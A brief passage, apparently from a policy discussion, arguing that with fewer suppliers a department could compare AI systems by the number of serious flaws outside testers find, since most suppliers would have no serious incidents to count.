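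With fewer suppliers, the department could instead count the serious flaws that outside testers find in each supplier's AI system. Fewer flaws would be weaker evidence than fewer incidents, but most suppliers would have no serious incidents to count, and testers can look for flaws in every system.
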